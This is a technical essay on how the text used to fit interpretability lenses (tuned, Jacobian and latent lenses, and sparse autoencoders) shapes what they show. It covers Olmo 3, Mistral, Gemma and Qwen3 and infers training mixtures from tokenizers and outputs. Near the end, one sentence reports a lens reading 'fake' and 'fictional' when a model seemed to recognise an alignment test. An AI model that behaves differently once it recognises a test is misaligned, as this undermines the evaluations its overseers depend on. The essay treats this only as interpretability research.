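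| Kind of text | Dolma 3 Mix (pretraining) | Dolmino (midtraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Papers in LaTeX | 0.9% | None |
| Question-and-answer data | None | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | None | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | None | 6.1% |

About 57 percent of Dolmino is text that the developers label synthetic, including all of its mathematics and half of its code.

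One rough way to measure the overlap between two mixtures is to take the smaller of the two percentages for each kind of text and add them up. By this measure, Dolmino overlaps with Dolma 3 Mix by about 42 percent. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages, so its overlap is about 76 percent. The measure ignores differences within each kind of text, and FineWeb-Edu's web pages are a special selection. Still, the lens chutommy offers as an alternative may well be closer to Olmo 3's pretraining data than the lens labelled "matched".

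There is still a reasonable case for Dolmino. The model trained on it late, so the final weights were adjusted to it more recently than to most of Dolma 3 Mix. Dolmino also contains question-and-answer data and worked solutions, which are closer to what many researchers want to read with a lens. But these are reasons to match a later stage of training or the text the lens will be used to read, and anyone who chooses Dolmino for them should say so instead of calling it the pretraining data.

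A closer match was available, because Ettinger and colleagues released the mixes for all three stages and a sample of about 150 billion tokens from the pretraining mix. The original tuned lens recipe needs 65.5 million training tokens. Drawing them in proportion from the three mixes would take about 63.9 million from Dolma 3 Mix, 1.1 million from Dolmino and 0.5 million from Longmino.

The model trained on all of that text, so such a lens would match the training data but wouldn't be fitted on held-out text. The institute also released the larger pool from which it selected the pretraining mix, and at most a third of the pool's web documents went into the mix. The rest could serve as held-out text, but they would match only Olmo 3's sources and not its mixture. When selecting the mix, the developers favoured pages with high quality scores, repeated the best of them up to seven times, and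 gave extra weight to subjects such as science and software.

People don't always use open data, either. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides Jacobian lenses for the same model, but fits them on 25 documents from the Pile instead of Olmo 3's own data. This follows the record of an existing lens for a Qwen model and makes the lenses easier to compare with it.

### What Mistral, Google and Qwen disclose

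Practitioners have much less information about the training data of the other three models. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) quotes Mistral as stating that its models handle English, French, Italian, German and Spanish, which identifies the languages but not the sources or proportions of the data.

chutommy's matched corpus for Mistral, SlimPajama, comes from RedPajama, the open copy of Meta's data for LLaMA. The label "matched" therefore depends on an assumption that Mistral's data resembled Meta's. For English, the assumption is plausible. SlimPajama has seven sources, as *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) notes, and it covers the types of text one would expect any general model to have seen. It is weaker for Mistral's other languages. Meta's description of the LLaMA data mentions 20 languages in the Wikipedia portion, which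 is only 4.5 percent of the mixture. If SlimPajama has similar shares, a lens fitted on it gets little practice with French or German, which Mistral names as supported languages.

Google described the data for the first Gemma models as "primarily-English data from web documents, mathematics, and code", according to Hayase and colleagues. chutommy's blend for Gemma 2 combines the same three kinds of data, with FineWeb-Edu as the web documents, so chutommy presumably followed this description or a similar one. Neither the description nor the page for the lenses gives proportions, so anyone repeating the fit from the page alone would have to guess them.

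*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens by distilling it from the 27B version, which means training it to reproduce the larger model's probabilities. Distillation changes the model's training targets, but the text still determines which hidden states occur, so the reasons for matching the text are the same as for any other model.

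Ettinger and colleagues criticise developers for not revealing their pretraining or midtraining data, and cite Qwen3 as one example. chutommy makes the careful choice not to offer a matched lens for Qwen3.

*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how further training changes what models express, lists "Qwen3-8B" as the finished chat model and "Qwen3-8B-Base" as the pretrained one. chutommy's page gives the Qwen model's name without "Base". If the page follows the official naming, the Qwen lenses are for a chat model, while the other nine are for base models. A difference between the Qwen and Mistral readings could then come from the model, from its later training or from a mismatch with the fitting corpus.

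### FineWeb-Edu as a default

chutommy fitted lenses for all four models on FineWeb-Edu and on the Pile's validation set. The Pile is the usual choice for tuned lenses, and FineWeb-Edu is a newer default. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) describes how its parent collection, FineWeb, takes 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The makers of FineWeb-Edu scored pages with a small statistical model and kept 1.3 trillion tokens, or less than 9 percent.

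FineWeb-Edu is clean, free to use and easy to sample, but narrow. Its educational pages presumably include few product listings, comment-section arguments or source files. This may do limited harm for Olmo 3, because its developers also kept only English web pages and favoured science and technology. For a model trained on a broader or more multilingual mixture, a FineWeb-Edu lens is more likely to do badly on other kinds of text, as lens B did in the toy example.

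Researchers also use FineWeb-Edu to stand in for undisclosed data outside interpretability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a sample of 13.6 million tokens as its pretraining corpus when training Qwen3-14B Base further. It mixes the sample with synthetic documents about animal welfare, and trains a control model on FineWeb-Edu alone for the same number of tokens. The comparison works whether or not Qwen had been trained on similar text, because both models get ordinary web text and the same amount of training. A tuned lens depends more on how closely the substitute resembles the original data, because the corpus determines the map that the lens learns.

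### Inferring the mixture from the tokenizer

Developers often publish a model's tokenizer even when they keep the model closed, because customers need it to estimate what their queries will cost. Hayase and colleagues found a way to recover the mixture of data a tokenizer was trained on from the tokenizer itself. Their method applies to byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text into a new token. The published list of merges therefore shows which pair was the most frequent at every step.

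Suppose the text consists of several categories, such as languages, with unknown shares $\alpha_i$. A researcher takes a sample of each category, applies the first $t-1$ merges and counts how often each pair $p$ occurs. Call this count $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$, scaled so that the samples are the same size. If the tokenizer's next merge was the pair $m^{(t)}$, then that pair must have been at least as common as every other:

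$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for all } p$$

A small example with invented counts shows how these inequalities narrow down the shares.

| Pair | Count in the English sample | Count in the code sample |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 1 | 50 |
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| Semicolon and new line | 0 | 40 |

Let $c$ be the share of code. If the tokenizer merged two spaces first, then $50c + (1-c)$ is at least $10c + 30(1-c)$, so code makes up at least 42 percent of the text. If it merged "t" and "h" next, then $10c + 30(1-c)$ is at least $40c$, so code makes up at most 50 percent. This assumes that the first merge leaves the other counts unchanged. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each adds more inequalities. Because the samples are never exactly the developer's text, some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues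 use linear programming to find the shares that minimize the total violation.

They tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known random mixtures, 100 for each setting. With ten natural languages, the typical error in a language's estimated share was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guessing. With five kinds of mostly English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers), it was about 1.3 points, because these have much of their vocabulary in common. The error also rose, to about 1.7 points, when Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web text in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles. Someone studying a commercial tokenizer has a similar problem, since they don't have samples of the developer's own text.

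The estimate closely matches an earlier one for a tokenizer whose training data is known. EleutherAI trained the GPT-NeoX tokenizer on the Pile, with extra weight on some parts, and the method estimates that 2.7 percent of the training data is non-English. The Pile's developers had estimated 2.6 percent for the Pile by other means.

The larger problem is that a tokenizer's training text may differ from the model's. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the LLaMA tokenizer's training text was 23.1 percent books and 11.3 percent web pages, while Meta reports that the model's was about 4.5 percent books and 82 percent web pages. They suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text, mainly books. A corpus for fitting a lens to LLaMA based on their estimate would have had far too many books and too few web pages. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Pythia and the first OLMo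 models use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, and Meta built Llama 3's by adding merges to GPT-3.5's.

For Mistral and Gemma, the method is more useful for finding what a corpus lacks than for setting exact weights. The five main languages in Mistral's tokenizer are the ones the company names, so adding French, Italian, German and Spanish text to SlimPajama would be sensible. The Gemma tokenizer appears to have been trained on 28.4 percent non-English text and 12.8 percent books, neither of which is listed in chutommy's blend. But Google derived the Gemma tokenizer from the one for its larger Gemini models, so the 28.4 percent may describe Gemini's data. That would explain why it fits poorly with Google's description of Gemma's data as primarily English.

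### Inferring the mixture from loss or output

A practitioner who has the model can measure its loss on many kinds of text to find which kinds it predicts well. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides samples for this from 546 domains of English text and code.

Low loss does not prove that a kind of text was in the training data, because some text is easy to predict. In the scores from the previous section, GPT-2 did better on court opinions than on pages linked from Reddit, the kind of text OpenAI collected to train it. Ranking these sources by loss would wrongly suggest that GPT-2 was trained mainly on court opinions. Comparing GPT-2 with another model helps avoid this mistake. The model trained on the Pile did much better on the same opinions, so GPT-2's score was poor for text of that kind.

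Magnusson and colleagues make such comparisons easier by releasing six one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different public corpus with the other settings held constant. A practitioner can check which of the six has strengths and weaknesses most like those of the model under study, using bits per byte if the tokenizers differ. Even the closest of the six corpora may not closely resemble that model's training data.

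High loss can also be misleading. Magnusson and colleagues found a model with a perplexity of 391,171 on RedPajama's academic papers and 14 on an overlapping set of papers in another corpus, Dolma. Lower perplexity is better, and 14 is a good score. The researchers point out that corpus makers can process the same kind of writing differently, so a high loss may mean only that the model never saw the subject in that format. The corpus used to fit a lens can likewise contain the right documents in the wrong format.

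Turning losses into proportions works even less well. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried it in *LLMSurgeon* on models with published mixtures. They counted how many of 5,000 documents from each domain appeared, based on their loss, to be training text, and treated the counts as shares. They scored the result with the same kind of overlap as in the Olmo 3 comparison above, where 100 percent is a perfect match. The loss method scored 34 percent for LLaMA 7B with six domains, while guessing equal shares would have scored about 35 percent.

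Their own method uses text that the model writes. They first train a classifier to recognise the domains and measure how often it confuses each pair. They then prompt the model neutrally, classify its output and correct the average result $\bar p$ for the known confusions by finding the shares $\pi$ that best fit

$$\bar p \approx C^\top \pi$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $C$ gives the classifier's average probabilities for text from domain $i$. For example, suppose the two domains are academic papers and web pages, and the classifier labels 80 percent of the papers and 10 percent of the web pages as papers. If it labels 24 percent of the model's output as papers, the corrected share is 20 percent, because $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.24$.

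| Models | Number of domains | Overlap with the published mixture |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, LLaMA 7B and 65B | 6 | 94 to 95% |
| Amber 13B | 6 | 79% |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | 17 | 62 to 66% |
| StarCoder | 87 programming languages | 30% |

The scores near 95 percent are less impressive given that guessing LLaMA's data was entirely web pages would have scored 82 percent. Luo and colleagues also worked under favourable conditions. They took the list of domains from each developer's documentation, and for the models with six domains they trained the classifier on SlimPajama, which is derived from a copy of LLaMA's data. Someone studying Gemma has no complete list of domains and no published mixture to check the answer against.

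The method also assumes that the model writes each kind of text much as it appeared in training. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and later training can distort this, which makes the method harder to apply to a chat model such as Qwen3 8B. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), such methods are likely to give only a rough profile of a closed model's data.

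A rough profile may be enough for a lens. In the toy example, suppose the true mixture is one tenth corpus A and nine tenths corpus B, and a researcher estimates A's share five percentage points too low or too high. On common text, at $h = 2$, the reading changes by less than 0.01. On rare text, at $h = -1$, it changes from −0.71 to −0.82 or −0.64, respectively. If the researcher leaves A out, the reading at $h = -1$ is −1, the furthest of these readings from the true value of 0. Leaving out a kind of text does more damage than getting its share slightly wrong, so it makes sense to look for missing languages and formats before refining percentages.

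### Borrowing another model's corpus for Qwen3

If a developer publishes no data, a practitioner can borrow a corpus from a developer who does. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found no public sparse autoencoders for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, so they trained their own from scratch for *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They used a sample of the pretraining corpus for SmolLM2-135M, a small open model from Hugging Face. EleutherAI had published the sample for training such tools. It is unknown how closely the corpus resembles Qwen3's own pretraining data.

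The autoencoders were good enough for the researchers' purpose. They looked for latents whose activations differed between answering school mathematics questions directly and reasoning step by step, then strengthened a few of these latents at the first token of a direct answer. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on the test questions rose from 34.5 to 60.0 percent, close to the 61.1 percent it reached when prompted to reason. Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy rose from 7.9 to 60.6 percent.

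So a borrowed corpus can produce latents that affect the model. But the experiment is a weak test of the corpus because it doesn't include a second Qwen3 autoencoder trained on other text. It also needed only a few latents for a very common kind of writing. The researchers chose them by their effect on mathematics questions, so the results would not show whether the autoencoder lacked other latents because SmolLM2's corpus rarely contained the relevant pattern.

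## Studies that use one corpus for every model, or text for reading images

Researchers who compare several models have a good reason to train every lens on the same corpus instead of matching each lens to its own model's pretraining data. Otherwise, a difference between two readings could come from the models or from the corpora. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* fits the lenses for all eight of its models on one sample of SlimPajama, with identical training settings. The models come from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families and have between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers argue that any differences between the lenses then reflect the models and not the training procedure.

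### What a common corpus holds constant

Let $M(m,c)$ be a measurement on model $m$ that uses a lens fitted on corpus $c$. It has four parts:

$$M(m,c) = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + \gamma_{mc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, and $\beta_c$ is an effect that the corpus has on every model alike. The last term, $\gamma_{mc}$, is the interaction, which depends on the particular pairing of model and corpus. With one corpus for both models, the difference between them is

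$$M(1,c) - M(2,c) = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1c} - \gamma_{2c})$$

Using one corpus for both models cancels the corpus term $\beta_c$, whereas using two matched corpora would leave $\beta_{c_1} - \beta_{c_2}$ in the result. But the interaction between model and corpus remains, and it may be large if the corpus is close to one model's pretraining data and far from the other's.

Two models can share the later layers of the toy network from the first section and still have different best lenses on the same corpus. Suppose the text produces the states of toy corpus A in the first model and those of toy corpus B in the second. The best lenses are then $1/3 + h/2$ and $h$, respectively. This is a real difference between the models, but only on that text, and another corpus could reverse it.

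This matters more than usual for the SlimPajama lenses because the researchers study the lens itself. They write it as $(I + A_\ell)h_\ell + b_\ell$ and break the correction $A_\ell$ into its singular directions, ordered by how strongly the lens acts along them. They measure how similar the leading input directions are from one layer to the next. In the toy example, the first model's correction is −1/2 and the second's is zero.

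The text directly affects these directions. The correction starts at zero, and each token's gradient is an error vector multiplied by that token's hidden state. Plain gradient descent can therefore build a correction only along directions in which the corpus's states have some component. AdamW, the optimizer used here, rescales each weight's update separately, so this limit no longer holds exactly, but the states still determine what the lens learns.

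Across the eight models, the similarity between neighbouring layers rises, levels off and falls. The researchers use this pattern to divide the network into three phases, which on average take up 19.8, 59.0 and 21.2 percent of its depth. In Qwen2.5, the middle phase grows by 0.89 layers for each layer added to the model, compared with 0.62 in OLMo 2. Using one corpus for every model removes $\beta_c$ from this comparison but not the interaction. The interaction probably affects comparisons between sizes within a family less, since those models presumably had more similar training data.

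The common corpus is less helpful for the main finding, which is that all eight models have the same three phases. If SlimPajama itself produced this pattern, every model would show it. The finding would be stronger if the pattern also appeared with other corpora. Some of the paper's evidence doesn't depend on a lens. For example, the number of directions that the hidden states effectively use grows until about the end of the first phase, and the layers' updates become up to ten times larger in the last phase. But these measurements also come from SlimPajama text.

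As a control, the researchers would need to fit lenses on a second corpus for at least one model in each family. They leave other corpora to future work, although fitting the lenses for a 1-billion-parameter model took them only a few hours. They would also need to refit on a fresh sample of SlimPajama to measure how much the phases move when the corpus stays the same.

### Held-out text and a different corpus

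The paper's check on validation text uses only SlimPajama. To see what it can detect, let $L_S$ be the loss on the training sample, $L_A$ the loss on new documents from the same corpus, and $L_B$ the loss on some other corpus. Then

$$L_B - L_S = (L_A - L_S) + (L_B - L_A)$$

The first bracket measures overfitting, and the second measures the effect of moving to other text. Comparing training and validation loss gives only the first. More training text from the same corpus shrinks the first bracket, but not necessarily the second. For the toy lens fitted on corpus B and tested on corpus A, the first bracket is zero and the second is 0.33.

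There was little room for overfitting anyway. The sample has 226.49 million tokens, but the stated schedule of 500 steps with $2^{18}$ tokens each uses only about 131 million. If the training program didn't repeat documents, it computed each batch's loss before the lens had trained on any of that text, so the training loss was already a loss on unseen text.

The composition of the sample also limits what an average loss can reveal.

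| Source | Training sample (million tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 130.33 | 57.5% |
| C4 (web pages) | 65.72 | 29.0% |
| ArXiv | 11.52 | 5.1% |
| GitHub | 9.66 | 4.3% |
| StackExchange | 7.31 | 3.2% |
| Wikipedia | 1.95 | 0.9% |

The validation text has nearly the same shares of each source. If the lens's loss doubled on Wikipedia alone, the average would rise by only about 1 percent, assuming the loss had been similar on every source. Separate losses for the six sources would show such a problem. A better test would be to fit a lens on five of the sources and measure its loss on the sixth, which changes the corpus without requiring new data.

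SlimPajama, which chutommy uses as the "matched" corpus for Mistral, serves here as a neutral corpus for two other model families, but no corpus is equally close to every model's training data.

### Lenses fitted on text and read on image questions

*What do your logits know?* has a wider gap between the fitting corpus and the material being read. It fits lenses on text from the Pile and uses them on three vision-language models as they answer yes-or-no questions about pictures.

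The researchers test how much other information about the picture remains in the model as it prepares a one-word answer. At every layer, the lens gives one score for "yes" and one for "no". They train a second, simple classifier on this series of scores to predict properties of the picture, and compare it with classifiers trained on the full hidden state and on the model's final logits. The table shows how well linear classifiers predict the colour of the object in the question. Guessing would score 0.12.

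| Model | Hidden state at the best layer | Lens scores for two tokens at every layer | Equal number of final logits | Two final logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

Only the lens column depends on the Pile, so the researchers' warning that final logits can leak details of a user's picture holds however good the lenses are. The choice of corpus does weaken their comparison between final logits and lens scores, and it isn't clear which way it biases the result. A lens that handles image states badly may discard information about colour that a better lens would keep. But a perfect lens would reproduce the model's two final logits at every layer, and those contain almost no information about colour. Some of the information in the lens scores may therefore come from the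 lens's poor fit.

The second classifier offers some protection because it is trained on image questions. It can correct for a lens that shifts or stretches every score in the same way, but it can't recover information the lens has dropped. The lens also reads only the position where the model is about to answer, which follows the text of the question. The hidden state there contains information from the picture, but it may still resemble ordinary text states more than the states at the picture's own positions do.

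The paper includes one check on image inputs, using photographs from MSCOCO. The researchers follow the lens's probability of "yes" through the layers and count how often the preferred answer flips. Flips become more frequent as they add noise to the picture or ask about less prominent objects, which they interpret as a delay in the model's decision. The lens clearly responds to the picture, and each model's lens is the same for clean and noisy pictures, so a change of lens can't explain the trend. But noise may also push the hidden states further from any that Pile text produces, in which case some of the extra flips would be lens errors.

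It would help separate these explanations to measure the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output on image questions, which the paper reports only for Pile text. It would also help to repeat the experiment with a lens fitted on image questions, and to compare the results with those from the plain logit lens.

### Lenses fitted on visual tokens

*LatentLens* reads the positions that the image itself occupies in a language model's input. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each one. A small network called a projector then turns these vectors into inputs for the language model, called visual tokens. In the paper's main experiments, the researchers train only the projector, on captioned images, and leave the language model unchanged.

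They then use GPT-5 to judge whether the words a lens gives for a visual token describe the corresponding part of the picture. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84.4 percent of 1,020 cases. The table gives the percentage of visual tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged over layers.

| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
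| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The researchers also fitted the tuned lens on visual tokens, so a mismatched corpus can't explain its poor results. They took these tokens from 2,000 pictures in PixMo-Cap, the collection they also used to train the projectors and test the lenses.

The gain of 1.8 points for the first pair may be due to chance. The main evaluation used 100 patches at each of nine layers, or 900 judgments. If the tuned lens was tested the same way and the judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points. The 9.1-point loss for OLMo is too large to attribute to chance.

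One possible cause is that the lens is trained to match the model's final output at each position. Caption training scored only the words of the caption, so the model was not trained to describe an image patch at its visual token. On pictures that contain writing, for example, the logit lens tends to give plausible next words instead of the words shown. A lens could therefore reach a low loss and still be rated poorly by the judge.

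That explanation fits OLMo's late layers less well, because the logit lens there is already close to the model's final output. The judge found 60 to 80 percent of the logit lens's readings interpretable at layers 24 and 30. The tuned lens scored 31 to 44 points lower in the late layers, despite starting from the same map. Poor fitting of the tuned lens seems a more likely cause. The 2,000 pictures supplied less than 2 percent as many tokens as the original recipe uses, while a translator for states with 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million weights. The paper reports the judge's scores but not the lenses' loss on held-out pictures, which would help settle the question.

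Fitting on visual tokens makes the comparison with the logit lens fairer, but it doesn't show how well a lens fitted on text would do. The states might be very unfamiliar to such a lens, because visual tokens often have vectors 10 to 100 times longer than those of text tokens. Because the model's final normalisation divides out most of this length, the lens's constant $b_\ell$ would have much less influence than it had on text, and most of the adjustment learned for the average state would be lost. The missing control is a text-fitted lens applied to the same patches and evaluated by the same judge.

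LatentLens needs no training, but it depends on a corpus. It runs about 3 million short descriptions from the Visual Genome collection through the language model, then finds the words in them whose hidden states are most similar to the visual token's. Keeping only 1 percent of the stored states lowered the average score from 71.6 to 67.3 percent across three model pairs, so the size of the corpus makes little difference. The researchers did not report a test that replaced the picture descriptions with news or fiction. They acknowledge that Visual Genome favours nouns and may work poorly for specialised scientific images. Some of LatentLens's large advantage over the tuned lens may come from its corpus, which is full of words for visible things.

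### Lenses fitted on the task itself

*Surrogate Fidelity* also fits its tuned lenses on the kind of material they read, namely BoolQ questions. The paper studies when an open model can stand in for a closed one. It compares two models' log-odds, the difference between the log-probabilities of "true" and "false", and how deleting a sentence from the prompt changes those log-odds. The main results use the models' final outputs, so the paper uses the lenses only to measure agreement between open models at each layer. That agreement starts low and rises about halfway through the network.

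The tuned lenses and the logit lens gave similar results, which is reassuring. But the check used only one seed and a sparse grid of layers, so it can't show how much the curves vary between fits or what happens at the skipped layers.

The measure of agreement also hides some effects of the corpus. The researchers use $r^2$, the squared correlation across prompts, which has the property that

$$r^2(ax + c,\; y) = r^2(x, y) \quad \text{for any } a \neq 0$$

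If changing the corpus only stretches the lens's log-odds or shifts them all by the same amount, $r^2$ stays the same. For example, the two toy lenses, $1/3 + h/2$ and $h$, give different readings for almost every state, but the readings are perfectly correlated. The choice of corpus would still matter in a study that uses the actual probability of "true" at layer 12, because stretching or shifting the log-odds can change that probability.

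Fitting on BoolQ trains the lens on the same prompt format it is later applied to, which protects comparisons between models on that task. But at the position where the answer begins, the lens repeatedly learns to predict which of the same two words the model will eventually choose. It could pick up patterns specific to BoolQ and make the model's answer look nearly settled at an early layer when it isn't. The logit lens gave similar results, which suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

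A control in the paper could test this further. With the logit lens, the researchers replaced "true" and "false" with 256 pairs of random words and found that agreement between models fell with depth instead of rising. They could repeat the control with the BoolQ lens and with a lens fitted on general text, using several seeds for each. Testing whether the choice of corpus matters requires comparing two lenses fitted on different text, because comparing a BoolQ lens with the logit lens shows only what fitting adds.

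## The Jacobian lens and its thousand pretraining-like prompts

All the lenses discussed so far, apart from the logit lens, learn to match the model's output. The Jacobian lens, which a team at Anthropic released in July 2026, does not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to find words that a hidden state disposes the model to say at some point, not necessarily next. In an example from *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, the page for one public version, the prompt is "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Around the middle of the network the lens shows "Italy", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and at a later layer it shows "euros".

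### An average of derivatives

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of a final-layer state changes when someone nudges one coordinate of an earlier state. The Jacobian lens averages these tables:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The nudge happens at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the response is at position $t'$, the same position or a later one. The average covers all values of $t$ and $t'$ and all prompts in the corpus. To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's normalisation and unembedding.

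*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains why later positions matter. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" before it is clear which ones it will need. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible one a few words later, so a lens based only on the next word tends to miss it.

Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts for a different reason. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how it is used in that context. Averaging is meant to leave only the general disposition. But that disposition is general only across the fitting corpus, so the choice of text partly defines what the lens measures.

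### Average slope and regression slope

Suppose again that the rest of the network computes $\max(0, h)$. The slope of this function is 1 at positive states and 0 at negative ones, so the average slope is the share of fitting states above zero. The table compares the resulting lens with a least-squares lens on two new corpora. The true output at $h = 2$ is 2.

| Corpus | States | Average slope | Jacobian reading at h = 2 | Least-squares lens | Least-squares reading at h = 2 |
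|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 + 0.75h | 2.25 |
| D | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 + 0.25h | 1.25 |

Moving from C to D triples the Jacobian reading and cuts the least-squares reading by almost half. The average slope counts every state equally, while least squares gives the most influence to states far from the mean. A change of corpus could therefore affect a Jacobian lens a good deal and a tuned lens hardly at all, or the reverse.

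In a real model, the final normalisation removes any overall scaling, so tripling everything would leave the list of words the same. The order changes when the corpus scales some directions more than others. Suppose one word depends on a first coordinate and another on a second, and a state has the value 2 on both. If the average slopes are 0.25 and 0.75, the lens ranks the second word higher, and a corpus that swaps the slopes reverses the order.

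Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when the two kinds of slope agree. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope $W^*$ exactly. Otherwise the gap is

$$W^* - J_\ell = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(h_\ell),\, r(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $f$ stands for the later layers and $r$ measures how far the distribution of states departs from a Gaussian at each point. In toy corpora C and D the gap is 0.5 and −0.5.

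This theorem doesn't remove the dependence on text. If the states in the toy network are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the common slope is 0.84 when their mean is 1 and 0.16 when it is −1. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, also object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few of their coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. But Yan and colleagues find that the errors shrink towards the output in Qwen3-8B, so the choice of text probably matters less in the last layers.

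The Jacobian lens has no constant term that could absorb the corpus's word frequencies, which is one reason it depends less on its corpus than a tuned lens does. Gurnee and colleagues found that in early layers, the tuned lens's constant accounted for almost all of the difference between it and the logit lens, and they concluded that the tuned lens was not using its input there.

The Jacobian lens also gives a definite answer for directions that never vary in the corpus. When a coordinate equals 5 on every token, as in the earlier example, many regression weights fit equally well. A derivative instead measures the effect of changing the coordinate slightly inside the model. If the network doubles the coordinate, the derivative is 2, even though the coordinate is constant in the corpus. But the derivative describes the network only near 5, and the response near 1 could be different.

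### Effects that cancel

Ostrow and colleagues describe what the averaging keeps. For a direction $v$ of unit length in the hidden state, they show that

$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a nudge along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the response stays the same across later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it stays the same across contexts. The overall topic of a document might have a steady effect on many later positions, while a word's part of speech matters only briefly. The paper's example of a context that changes how the model uses information is a prompt stating that "today is opposite day".

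All three factors are averages over the corpus. Suppose a nudge raises a word's score by 1 in encyclopaedia articles and lowers it by 1 in program code. The average effect is 0.8 in a corpus with nine parts articles to one part code, and zero in an even split. Adding more prompts in the same proportions wouldn't change either average. A broad corpus thus removes strong effects that depend on context, as Gurnee and colleagues want, while a narrow corpus may keep an effect that holds only for one kind of text.

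Ostrow and colleagues also compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models, using prompts from Wikipedia, Python code, mathematics, news and other sources. The average looked quite unlike the individual Jacobians. This comparison doesn't measure how much a lens averaged over Wikipedia text would differ from one averaged over Python code.

Some parts of the text also affect the lens more than others. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. When they built the lens from only the largest fifth of the pairs, the number of places where it showed an expected intermediate concept among its top ten words rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt, averaged over six tasks. One kind of text may therefore have much more or less influence on the lens than its share of the corpus's tokens would imply.

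### What Anthropic discloses about the text

Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lenses on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens (128,000 tokens in total). The original tuned lens recipe uses 512 times as many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the source only as a "pretraining-like distribution". Anthropic also calls it a "generic web-text corpus" in the instructions for the accompanying code, *jacobian-lens*, but includes no text with the release. Neither description specifies sources, languages or proportions, so an outsider can't draw a second sample from the same distribution or compare it with the pretraining data of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study.

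With only 1,000 sequences, the average can include very few from rare sources. A source as rare as the Enron emails in the Pile would supply only one or two.

Sequence length matters too. No state used for fitting has more than 127 tokens before it, and the lens never measures an effect more than 127 tokens ahead. Yet Gurnee and colleagues also apply the lens to alignment evaluations, where the model acts as an assistant and may have a much longer context. They report convincing readings, such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test. The text in these evaluations is quite different from the fitting corpus, and comparing the lens with one fitted on assistant transcripts would show how much that difference matters.

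Gurnee and colleagues tested many variants of the method. They changed the target layer, held the model's attention patterns fixed, restricted the response to the present token or to future ones, and replaced the mean with the median. They also varied the number of prompts. They report that their qualitative results are robust to such choices.

The researchers discuss the kind of text in one short paragraph of their appendix, where they say they "experimented with restricting the distribution" and with leaving out some token positions. Both of their examples involve positions: they dropped the first few tokens of each sequence, or positions where the next token isn't a letter or digit. None of the changes gave a meaningful improvement. They name no alternative corpus and plot no scores for one, so the paper does not establish that the lens is robust to a change from, say, web pages to code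 or conversations.

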